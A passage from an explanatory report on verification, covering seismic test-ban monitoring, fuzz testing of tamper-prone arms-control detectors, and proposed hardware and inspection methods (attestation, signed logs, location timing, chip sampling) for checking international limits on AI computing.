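A 500-tonne explosion would have a magnitude of about 4.2 and produce a signal about 30 times as strong as that of a magnitude 2.75 event. The formula is less reliable for very small explosions, but the yield it gives in this case is about five tonnes, if nothing muffled the blast. According to NDTV, DiNanno said China had muffled it by "decoupling", which weakens the seismic waves from an underground explosion. China denied the accusation and said the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own tests.

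Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, sets out three possibilities: a test took place but was too small for the network to detect, the IDC missed it, or there was no test. Signatures cannot help choose between them, because a valid signature on the Kazakh recording would show only that nobody had altered it since signing, and the dispute is about what shook the ground. Decoupling also leaves the data authentic, because it weakens the signal before it reaches any sensor.

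The accusation would be even harder to assess if the only clear recording came from a station in the accused or accusing country. Better detection would help because recordings from more stations could be compared. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

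### Testing a detector with random settings

Comparing stations works only when there is an event to compare. An inspector who suspects that somebody has altered an instrument can test it directly. But altered software may behave normally during a test and produce false data only when it matters, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in tests but not on the road.

Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, which *Science & Global Security* published in 2025, propose a way round this for detectors that measure nuclear warheads. In ordinary *fuzz testing*, programmers feed random inputs to software to see whether it crashes. *Differential* fuzz testing gives two versions of a program the same random inputs and compares the results. Vavrek and colleagues apply the idea to a physical instrument:

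1. Before giving the detector to the host, the inspector measures a radioactive source many times, with different random settings each time. The inspector keeps the settings secret.
2. The host examines the detector and may tamper with it.
3. When the detector comes back, the inspector measures the same source with the same sequence of settings and compares each result with the original.

Host countries have had opportunities to tamper with inspectors' equipment. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that limited deployed warheads until February 2026, inspectors had to send their equipment to the host 30 days before an inspection, and the host stored it between uses.

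Two honest measurements of a radioactive source never match exactly, because radioactive decay is random. Vavrek and colleagues therefore divide each spectrum into 1,024 energy channels and calculate

χ²/ν = (1/1,024) × the sum over all channels of (*x* − *y*)² / (*x* + *y*),

where *x* and *y* are the counts in the same channel in the two measurements. If a channel has 100 counts the first time and 110 the second, it contributes 100/210, or about 0.5, which chance easily explains. If it has 100 and then 150, it contributes 2,500/250, or 10. The average over all the channels should be about 1 if nothing has changed.

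The team tested the method on a sodium iodide detector and a small caesium-137 source, taking 100 measurements of 30 seconds each. In one experiment, altered software added 10% to the counts whenever the detector's clock read between 2 and 3 pm, the supposed inspection time. This could hide the removal of a tenth of the radioactive material from a warhead. The random settings included clock times from 1 to 4 pm, so about a third of the measurements should have triggered the false counts. Of the 100 measurements, 38 exceeded the alarm threshold of 2, compared with none when the software was unaltered.

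In the other experiment, the software added or removed counts to bring the total close to an expected value. The random settings changed the true total, which made the software's corrections detectable in 70 of the 100 measurements. The team had to raise the threshold to 4, probably because the detector's response had drifted with its surroundings. Even then, the unaltered detector set off one apparent false alarm on its first measurement, possibly because of a start-up fault. Choosing the threshold after seeing the data makes the method look better than it might in the field, where an inspector would have to set the threshold in advance.

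This approach needs measurements from before the host had the detector. An inspector who later thinks of a new test has no baseline for it, and detectors already in use may have no baseline at all. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) therefore compares a suspect detector with a second one, a "golden copy" that would stay in the inspector's laboratory.

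The experiment used three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, including one detector that dated from 1985 or earlier. Each detector made 100 measurements of 30 seconds with normal software and 100 with altered software. The altered software duplicated each count with a probability of one half, but only on Sundays. The clock was set to random times across a full week, so about one in seven measurements with the altered software should have triggered the duplication.

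Tampering was harder to spot because even untampered detectors differ from one another. Comparisons between them mostly gave values of about 3 to 15, so a fixed threshold of 2 or 4, as in the earlier work, would have produced false alarms. The values also varied with the pulse-width setting. When Li and colleagues plotted the results against pulse width, the normal measurements formed a curve and the tampered ones lay clearly above it. They could see the difference by eye but had not yet devised an automatic test. They also did not try smaller changes, such as the 10% change in the earlier experiment, which might be hidden by the ordinary differences between detectors.

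Both methods can miss software that waits for a trigger the inspector doesn't reproduce. Vavrek and colleagues give the example of software that acts only when it recognises weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, so a test with caesium would never reveal it. Temperature changes or accidental damage can cause false alarms. The researchers present fuzz testing as one of several tools that could make cheating too difficult or expensive, though not impossible.

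Both experiments concern arms-control detectors, and neither involved an IMS station. The closest match would be the gamma-ray detector at a radionuclide station, where 100 measurements of 30 seconds would take 50 minutes. Comparison with a golden copy would be especially useful there, because hosts have controlled most stations for years. But an independent person would have to bring the radioactive source and supervise the test, and the host would keep the detector afterwards. Testing a seismometer would require a known movement instead of a radioactive source. A successful test would show that the instrument was sound, but not that the host had given it the right filter or left the ground around it undisturbed.

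### Threats, safeguards and remaining gaps

The table includes swapped filters and withheld data, which a valid signature also fails to reveal.

| Threat | Main safeguards | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| False input to a sensor | Locked vaults; comparison within an array and with other stations | Small events that only one station records clearly |
| Local noise that hides a signal | Monitoring of the background for sudden changes | Deliberate noise can look like ordinary traffic or industry |
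| Interference between the sensor and the authenticator | Signing in the digitiser; sealed housings; intrusion switches | The sensor's cable carries unsigned signals, and somebody may defeat a switch |
| Misuse of a private key | Keys that never leave the token; enclosures that erase them; comparison with other stations | A short false recording during a quiet period |
| Altered detector or software | Inspection; possibly fuzz testing, which is still experimental | Changes that stay inactive during the test |
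| Muffled explosion | More sensitive detection; on-site inspection once the treaty is in force | Tests below the network's threshold, with no inspections yet |
| Swapped filter | Checks of natural radioactivity; door records; repeat measurements | A substitute of the right age, installed before the first count |
| Withheld data | Availability records; stored data; stations in other countries | Short-lived evidence may decay before anyone else can measure it |

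## How could AI chips and AI data centres produce reports that reveal tampering?

States that agreed to limit AI development would need to check one another's AI data centres, which house the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. They would want to know how many of these chips exist, where they are and what large computations they run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared computing. A state would have to show that the large computations it declares are genuine and follow the rules, and that it runs no others, either in known AI data centres or in hidden ones. A large computation here is one that uses thousands of chips for several months, so an agreement could ignore small users.

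No such agreement exists yet, and as of early December 2026 no law appears to require AI chips or AI data centres to send signed reports on any of these matters. US export controls come closest. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces them, requires certain approved AI data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). These are ordinary company records that no chip has signed.

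A further US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it would stop customers from getting round export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence if they know that an AI data centre will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more computing power than that of roughly 760 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip. The rule depends on what exporters know about their customers' plans, which they learn largely from the customers, so signed usage reports could provide a check.

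*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations, two of which rely on chips that would automatically report their location or any unauthorised use. Both methods need a chip that can prove its identity.

### A key inside the chip

Some AI chips, including the H100, come with a manufacturer's certificate and a built-in private key. *Remote attestation* uses this key to prove which chip is answering and what software controls it:

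1. A distant computer, the verifier, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip hashes its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and its security settings.
3. The chip signs these hashes together with the random number.
4. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number.
5. The verifier compares the hashes with the manufacturer's reference values for approved firmware.

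If the owner has altered the firmware, its hash will not match the reference value. An old answer also fails the check, because it contains the wrong random number.

NVIDIA already offers this check through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that is free to owners of its chips. Owners can choose to install a program that collects the signed evidence on their computers, and NVIDIA's servers check it daily or on request. The service can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but can only monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. When NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, it stressed that its chips contained no hardware tracking technology or kill switches.

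NVIDIA designed the service to help owners run their chips efficiently, and a government that distrusted an owner would find gaps in it. The program also gathers figures on power and usage, but NVIDIA describes signatures only on the integrity evidence, so a dishonest owner might be able to send invented usage figures with a valid attestation.

A foreign government would also have to trust NVIDIA, which designs the chip, supplies the reference values and announces the result. Outside experts could check for a hidden weakness by scanning a chip's physical layout and comparing it with the published design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem.

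### A log that the owner cannot quietly rewrite

Attestation shows what firmware a chip has now, but not what the chip computed last week. Approved firmware could record the chip's computations in a *hash-chained log*, in which every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The chip would then sign the latest hash and send it to the verifier.

Suppose a group of chips logs the hours it spends training AI models: 5 on Monday, 20 on Tuesday and 8 on Wednesday. The toy hash from the earlier signature example will do here. Each entry contains the day's hours followed by the previous hash, starting from 0:

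- Monday: (1 × 5) + (2 × 0) = 5, so the hash is 5.
- Tuesday: (1 × 20) + (2 × 5) = 30, so the hash is 30.
- Wednesday: (1 × 8) + (2 × 30) = 68, which leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 33, so the hash is 2.

With the private key 7 from the same example, the signature on Wednesday's hash is 29, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 33. The verifier receives the hash and signature that night. A month later, before an inspection, the owner changes Tuesday's 20 hours to 4.

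| Entry | Original hours | Original hash | Hours after the change | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 30 | 4 | 14 |
| Wednesday | 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

The edit changes Tuesday's hash and every later one. An inspector who recomputes the chain ends with 3, but cubing the signature, 29, leaves a remainder of 2. Deleting Tuesday's entry wouldn't help either, because Wednesday's hash would become 18. With numbers this small, the owner could make the chain end with 2 again by also changing Wednesday's hours to 7, but a real hash function would prevent this.

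Even an owner who had stolen the private key could not change Tuesday's entry unnoticed, because the verifier already has Wednesday's hash. The chain does not protect entries that the chip has not yet reported. If the owner deleted Wednesday's entry before the chip reported it, the remaining two entries would still form a valid log. Frequent reports leave less time for such deletions, and the verifier can easily notice a missing report.

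Frequent reports would not need much capacity. If 100,000 chips each send a signed 1-kilobyte report every ten minutes, the total is

100,000 × 144 × 1,000 bytes = 14.4 gigabytes a day,

less than half of what the test-ban stations send to Vienna. The verifier would have to check about 167 signatures a second, which an ordinary computer can do. The larger post-quantum signatures of the ML-DSA standard would raise the total to about 48 gigabytes.

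Secrecy is a harder problem, since a company's usage logs could reveal how it builds its models. An AI data centre could keep the logs on site and combine each ten-minute batch into a single 32-byte hash, using the pairwise method described earlier for archives. It would send only the hashes, which would total less than 5 kilobytes a day. Inspectors could later choose entries at random, examine them under confidential conditions and check that they matched the hashes. Each entry would need to include a secret random number, or outsiders could guess its contents and test their guesses against the hash.

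### Accounting for every chip-hour

An intact log may still list a forbidden training run as something harmless. Inspectors can check the entry by repeating part of the computation. The chips save copies of the model at intervals, and the inspectors start from one copy, run the declared program on the declared data and check whether the result matches the next copy. They would need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the model. Small numerical differences between runs of the same program on the same data complicate the comparison. Baker and colleagues also warn that a cheat might design data or code to pass a partial rerun.

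Once inspectors have confirmed most of the declared work, they can ask whether the remaining computing time would be enough for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "compute accounting".

Suppose an agreement bans unapproved training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 working at about 40% of its top speed performs roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours. An AI data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm what the chips did for 6.9 million of those hours, the other 300,000 would supply only about 4% of the chip-hours needed for a forbidden run.

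That would be reassuring for one site, but 24 sites with the same gap could together complete the whole run. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make such cooperation easier, perhaps among groups of around 5,000 chips. Inspectors would therefore have to add up unexplained hours across all sites over many months. The limit would also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

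### Locating a chip by timing its answers

A signed answer can also show roughly where a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, checks that the reply carries that chip's signature and converts the delay into a distance. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

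Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer over fibre, and about 25 even if the signal travelled through empty space.

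An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away than it is. This may hide the chip's location, but it cannot make a chip elsewhere appear to be in Singapore. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that fast private lines could make a chip seem nearer than it is. This would work if the verifier assumed the slower speeds of ordinary internet traffic. At an assumed 100 kilometres per millisecond, a 20-millisecond round trip suggests a distance of 1,000 kilometres, but over a direct fibre line the chip could be 2,000 kilometres away. A verifier who wants proof should use the physical limit on signal speed, even though this leaves a larger area where the chip could be.

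Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would not reveal a theft from a warehouse until the chip failed to report. An intruder who took over the servers could also falsify the timings.

A rough version of a location check based on network delays has worked on H100s. NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing location software that uses delays to its own servers, although its description of Fleet Intelligence does not mention such a check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says the service could indicate which country a chip is in, but that NVIDIA would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

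*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes timing checks backed by physical inspections as the most robust and feasible way to locate chips. CSET expects this approach to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. It wants a certified third party to run the servers used for the timing checks, because a chip maker would have a conflict of interest.

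Inspections also have weaknesses. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers. An inspector could have caught the dummies by switching on a few machines and checking whether their chips produced a signed response. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would leave little time to bring them back from another country.

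### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which could make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

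The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm this.

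The Chip Security Act might not produce signed reports even if it passes. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Timing checks would qualify, but so could inspections or a company's written assurance. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but not random ones, so owners might have time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. A written assurance would be even weaker, because it relies on the company under suspicion to tell the truth.

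### Devices outside the owner's control

Inspectors could also install their own measuring devices, so they would not have to rely on reports from the chips themselves. The devices would sign their readings with keys the owner does not hold. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds, network taps and analogue sensors such as power meters, and some versions could work with existing chips.

A network tap copies the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can compare the traffic with the declared work. The copied data would reveal a great deal about that work, so both sides would have to examine the device beforehand and agree on how to analyse the data confidentially. Nobody has yet worked out how to use the data to show that the chips ran the declared computation and nothing else.

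Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler approach of limiting traffic. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text, so the chips can still answer users' questions. Training across many such groups would be impractical because the groups must repeatedly exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, one uncompressed set of updates takes up 200 gigabytes, while a 1,000-word reply takes up about 6 kilobytes. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not see the owner's code.

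A power meter reveals less. At full load, 10,000 H100s use about 7 megawatts, or 168 megawatt-hours a day, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the log shows the chips were idle for half the day, the meter should record little more than half that. A higher reading would suggest unlogged work. But permitted and forbidden computations may use similar amounts of power, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell them apart from power measurements alone if a state was trying to disguise the difference. Inspectors would also have to check that no cable bypassed the meter. Wasil and colleagues pointed out that a state could hide all of an AI data centre's power consumption by building the centre inside a power plant.

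### If the owner opens the machine

Owners keep their chips in their possession for years, and researchers with physical access have already defeated some current attestation hardware. An owner who copied a chip's key could install a decoy that answered every challenge correctly from the approved address, while the real chip ran elsewhere.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which seals an AI chip and a "guarantee processor" in one enclosure. The guarantee processor can sign data from itself and from the AI chip. Like Sandia's monitoring device for arms control, the enclosure erases the private key if anyone tampers with it. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside the chip.

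*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares this with a tamper-evident enclosure, which only leaves a visible sign of tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler to build because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. It may be enough where inspectors can visit and misuse does not have to be stopped immediately. A third type derives the key from the enclosure's physical properties, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key.

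Enclosures that respond to tampering already protect small cryptographic processors, and a US standard, FIPS 140, sets out how to test them. AI chips are harder to enclose because they need powerful cooling, and every opening for coolant is a possible way in. An enclosure could surround one chip or a whole rack. One enclosure per rack would be easier to manage, but a false alarm could then erase the keys of every chip inside, and some current racks hold 72 chips.

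*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. A program makes the parts of the chip race to update a shared counter. The order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip and forms a fingerprint. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer records its fingerprints for many random starting numbers. The verifier later sends the chip one of these numbers, using each only once, and compares the answer with the record.

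In a test on 24 H200 chips, a single answer identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two answers identified it every time. The sample was small, and Tee and Happel have not yet established whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age or change temperature.

Slow run time may be the bigger obstacle to using fingerprints for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip about 2,900 kilometres without a suspicious delay. Fingerprints look more useful for confirming a chip's identity during an inspection, when its location is known.

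Baker and colleagues also call for security circuits with published designs, so that rival states can examine them before manufacturers build them into new chips. No single remedy would have to work perfectly if inspectors combined several that fail in different ways. For example, copying a key would not change the readings on a power meter.

### How soon could any of this work?

The estimates below come from Scher and Thiergart in November 2024, except the one for timing checks, which Avellar and Grunewald published in 2026.

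| Measure | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | Less than a year |
| Timing checks for export controls | About a year |
| Secure processor and enclosure fitted to existing chips | One to two years to develop, then a year to produce and install |
| New chips that can securely report their location | At least two years, then more than a year to replace most existing chips |

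The estimates for timing checks and secure new chips differ mainly because they are based on different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, so a method can be useful even if some smugglers evade it. Scher and Thiergart imagine a government that is willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating and has the chips in its own laboratories. They think timing checks would be easy to add to chips but would probably not be secure against such a government.

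In the two years since their estimate, attestation has become a commercial product, but successful attacks on such hardware show that it is not yet ready for rival states to rely on. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. But they expect that states could get round both the chips' own features and the separate devices until both have undergone much more research, trial use and testing by friendly experts who try to break them.

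Some measures need no new hardware. Governments could set up a registry, count chips in known AI data centres and watch them with cameras as soon as they agreed to admit inspectors. They could also protect whistleblowers and interview staff, though these measures work less well if only a few loyal people know about a violation. An agreement reached in the next year or two would have to rely mainly on these methods, with signed chip reports as supporting evidence.

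## How far does the comparison between test-ban stations and AI hardware hold?

Writers on AI verification take most of their nuclear lessons from inspections and few from the test-ban network. The most detailed comparison is Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker, later first author of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

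Baker studied three kinds of agreement. Under non-proliferation treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. The United States and Russia checked limits on each other's missiles with satellites and inspectors. Test bans rely mainly on distant sensors. For each kind, the strongest system has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems did fail.

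Baker discusses the test-ban network in only a few short passages and groups it with satellites and radar as a way of watching a state from outside. This overlooks that many of the network's stations are inside the states under suspicion and are run by local institutions, which is the feature most relevant to AI chips.

Baker's lessons for AI concern three obstacles, and the evidence comes mostly from inspections:

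- **Secrecy.** Nearly all states tell the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design.
- **Cost.** By Baker's rough estimate, inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than the IAEA's verification work, which had a budget of about $150 million in 2022.
- **Lack of precedent.** Strong systems grew out of weak ones. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors.

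The last of these lessons draws partly on the test ban, because states kept building sensor stations while the treaty was stalled. Baker concludes that all three obstacles could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. But developers would first have to find secure, affordable and private ways to inspect chips, which they have not yet done.

Other writers also favour inspections. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the agency's monitoring a "vital role model". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) suggests that inspectors could count chips under an arrangement like the START missile treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds lessons from chemical weapons inspections and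 banking rules against money laundering. The preference makes sense because limiting AI means keeping track of objects and their use, whereas a test ban requires detecting a sudden event.

### What carries over

The comparison is most useful for protecting data, because a signature works equally well on a power reading and on a recording of ground motion.

| Feature of the test-ban network | Equivalent for AI hardware | What changes |
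|---|---|---|
| Signing at the source | The chip or a separate sensor signs each record before the owner's computers handle it | The owner can take a chip apart in a laboratory |
| Keys certified by several parties | Witnesses from rival states watch the factory create the keys | Today the manufacturer certifies its own chips |
| Signed commands | Several states must sign new firmware and requests for logs | A command might disable the chips |
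| Alarms carried in the data | Each report says whether anyone has opened the enclosure | False alarms multiply with the number of enclosures |
| Availability targets | Every chip must report on time | A small permitted gap can hide a large computation |
| Raw data that every party can check | Every state receives hashes, and inspectors see the records | Most states must rely on the inspectors' judgement |

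Witnesses could not visit every chip, but they could watch a few production lines. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). This concentration is also a danger, because a weakness planted during design or manufacture would spread through a whole production run. For this reason, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such a weakness as a more serious threat from governments than attacks on individual chips. The witnesses would therefore also need to examine finished chips.

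Commands to AI hardware need stronger protection than commands to a test-ban station, where the worst outcome is a blinded sensor. Some AI proposals would let an authority disable chips remotely, which could cripple another country's industry. The IAEA has no such power over nuclear plants. If states accepted remote disabling at all, they would need a rule like the one for station certificates, which requires several officers from different countries to approve each decision.

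The 98% availability target for seismic stations would be too low for AI hardware. An AI data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. If 2% could go unreported, the owner could hide 17.5 million chip-hours, enough for two of the 10²⁵-operation training runs in the earlier example. Ruling out even one run would require a target of about 99.2%, or a power meter to confirm that chips were switched off when they weren't reporting.

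False alarms pose a similar problem. If each of the 100,000 chips had its own enclosure, and each enclosure gave one false alarm a century, inspectors would face about three a day. With one enclosure for each rack of 72 chips, they would face about 14 a year.

### A witness or a self-report?

*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on geoengineering, points out that the test-ban network detects tests independently, so its measurements are themselves the main evidence. The network's seismometers play no part in the explosions they record, whereas an AI chip's log is a record of its owner's activity made by the owner's own machine. The log is therefore closer to a declaration, although it is harder to falsify than an ordinary one.

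Declarations alone have a poor record. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and Wasil and colleagues blame relying too much on self-reporting for its failure to detect the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. Defectors eventually exposed the programme.

Independent sensors are the best available answer. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current that an NVIDIA H200 drew during AI training, AI use and other work. In some recordings, the chip was secretly training a model while supposedly serving users. Inspectors would face this kind of deception, but in a data centre with thousands of chips running at once. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes an independent record of the data entering and leaving a group of chips. This would help inspectors check declared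 work but would not reveal undeclared chips.

Like the power meters described earlier, such sensors are better evidence of how busy the chips were than of what they computed. They would also be on the suspect's premises, but so are many test-ban stations.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that the analogy misleads, because arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. This objection is serious for a treaty that limits what AI models can do, but it matters less for one that limits chips or operations, which inspectors can count. Baker and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a state could fully obey such a limit and still build something dangerous. A test ban doesn't have this problem, because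 the explosion itself is what it forbids.

### Can anyone else detect the violation?

Stations in many countries would record a large explosion, but a training run may leave no trace outside the building except its power use and heat. Those traces can show that an AI data centre exists and is running, but not what it is computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that monitoring from outside is therefore of limited use, and that the state being monitored has to cooperate.

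Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification as a substitute: the chips' own security features, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, a cheat would escape all six once in 64 attempts. But the chips, taps and sensors may all be in the same building, within reach of the same staff, and a few loyal employees could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. If the six layers amounted to two independent checks, the cheat would escape one time in four.

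The comparison is weakest on outside evidence. The test-ban network lacks it only for small explosions, but for AI computations it is normally missing.

### Secret workloads

Every signatory can examine test-ban recordings, but few governments or companies would share records of their AI work so freely. Those records could reveal a company's methods and what an army uses AI for.

Harack and colleagues propose an AI data centre that rival states have jointly checked. It would examine confidential records and release only the result. Each state would have to be sure that the hardware and software did nothing else. This is difficult, but it resembles the mutual inspection of equipment in arms control. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make agreements credible without exposing state or company secrets.

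A *privacy-preserving proof* would require less trust. The owner would prove mathematically that a computation followed the rules, without revealing anything else. This may eventually be the best answer, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, existing methods for proving how an owner trained a model are not yet provably secure, and no practical system can handle the largest training runs at an acceptable cost.

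Until then, inspectors would have to check some records on site against the reported hashes. If every state stored the hashes, each state's inspectors could use their own copy. But a state without an inspector present could not repeat the analysis, although it can with seismic data.

### Hundreds of stations, millions of chips

The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That is roughly 63,000 for every test-ban station.

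Inspectors could not examine them all, but they could check a random sample. Baker suggests that they pick identification numbers from a register and ask the owners to produce those chips. If a share *f* of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are missing, a sample of 230 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The IAEA aims for the same probability when checking for diversion of the most sensitive nuclear materials. The sample size needed depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the total number of chips. If 10,000 of the 20.2 million chips had disappeared, inspectors would need to check about 4,650, which seems manageable for an international agency.

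Sampling needs identification numbers that are hard to copy, records of broken and discarded chips, and deadlines too short for an owner to fetch a chip from a hidden site. If states provided these, sampling would be a strong way to deal with the large number of chips. The political obstacle is greater. Krawec rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware inventories as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

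### Chips that nobody has registered

The test-ban network can detect an explosion that nobody declared, but an unregistered AI chip sends no reports, and inspectors who sample from a register will never pick it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first with unregistered chips as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It looked only for large AI data centres, and the ones it identified house just 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips may remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

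Satellites can help find large sites. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Whether that is good enough depends on what the agreement prohibits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three such limits if each H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, as in the earlier example.

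| Hidden H100s | What is visible outside | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a building of this size | 3 days | 30 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 30 days | 10 months | 82 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 815 years |

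A single site small enough to escape satellite detection would need decades under the highest limit, while a shipping container would need ten months under the lowest. Several sites working together would be faster, and a state that disguised its buildings might hide more than 10,000 chips in one place.

Tracking chips from the factory is a strong way to account for future production, because so few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart consider it more promising than searching for secret AI data centres. It does little to find chips that have already disappeared, and for those states would need intelligence and whistleblowers. Baker found that the IAEA had investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, in three of them mainly or only because of tips from intelligence agencies. So intelligence can work, but nobody outside the agencies knows how much they miss. A government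 may also keep a tip to itself or invent one, so inspectors need the right to visit suspected sites.

### Is the IAEA's remote monitoring a closer model?

The IAEA installs its own cameras, item counters and radiation detectors in nuclear plants that others operate. Tamper-indicating devices protect the equipment, which authenticates its data. If the cameras and seals show that nobody has touched a store of plutonium, the agency can rely on its last count without measuring everything again.

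| | Test-ban station | IAEA monitor | Monitor in an AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the device? | Usually an institution in the host state | The IAEA | Ideally someone other than the owner |
| What does it observe? | Mostly distant events | Declared material in the same plant | Declared chips in the same building |
| Who sees the data? | All signatories | The IAEA, in confidence | Probably only inspectors |
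| Would sensors elsewhere notice a violation? | Yes, if the explosion is large | Rarely | Rarely |

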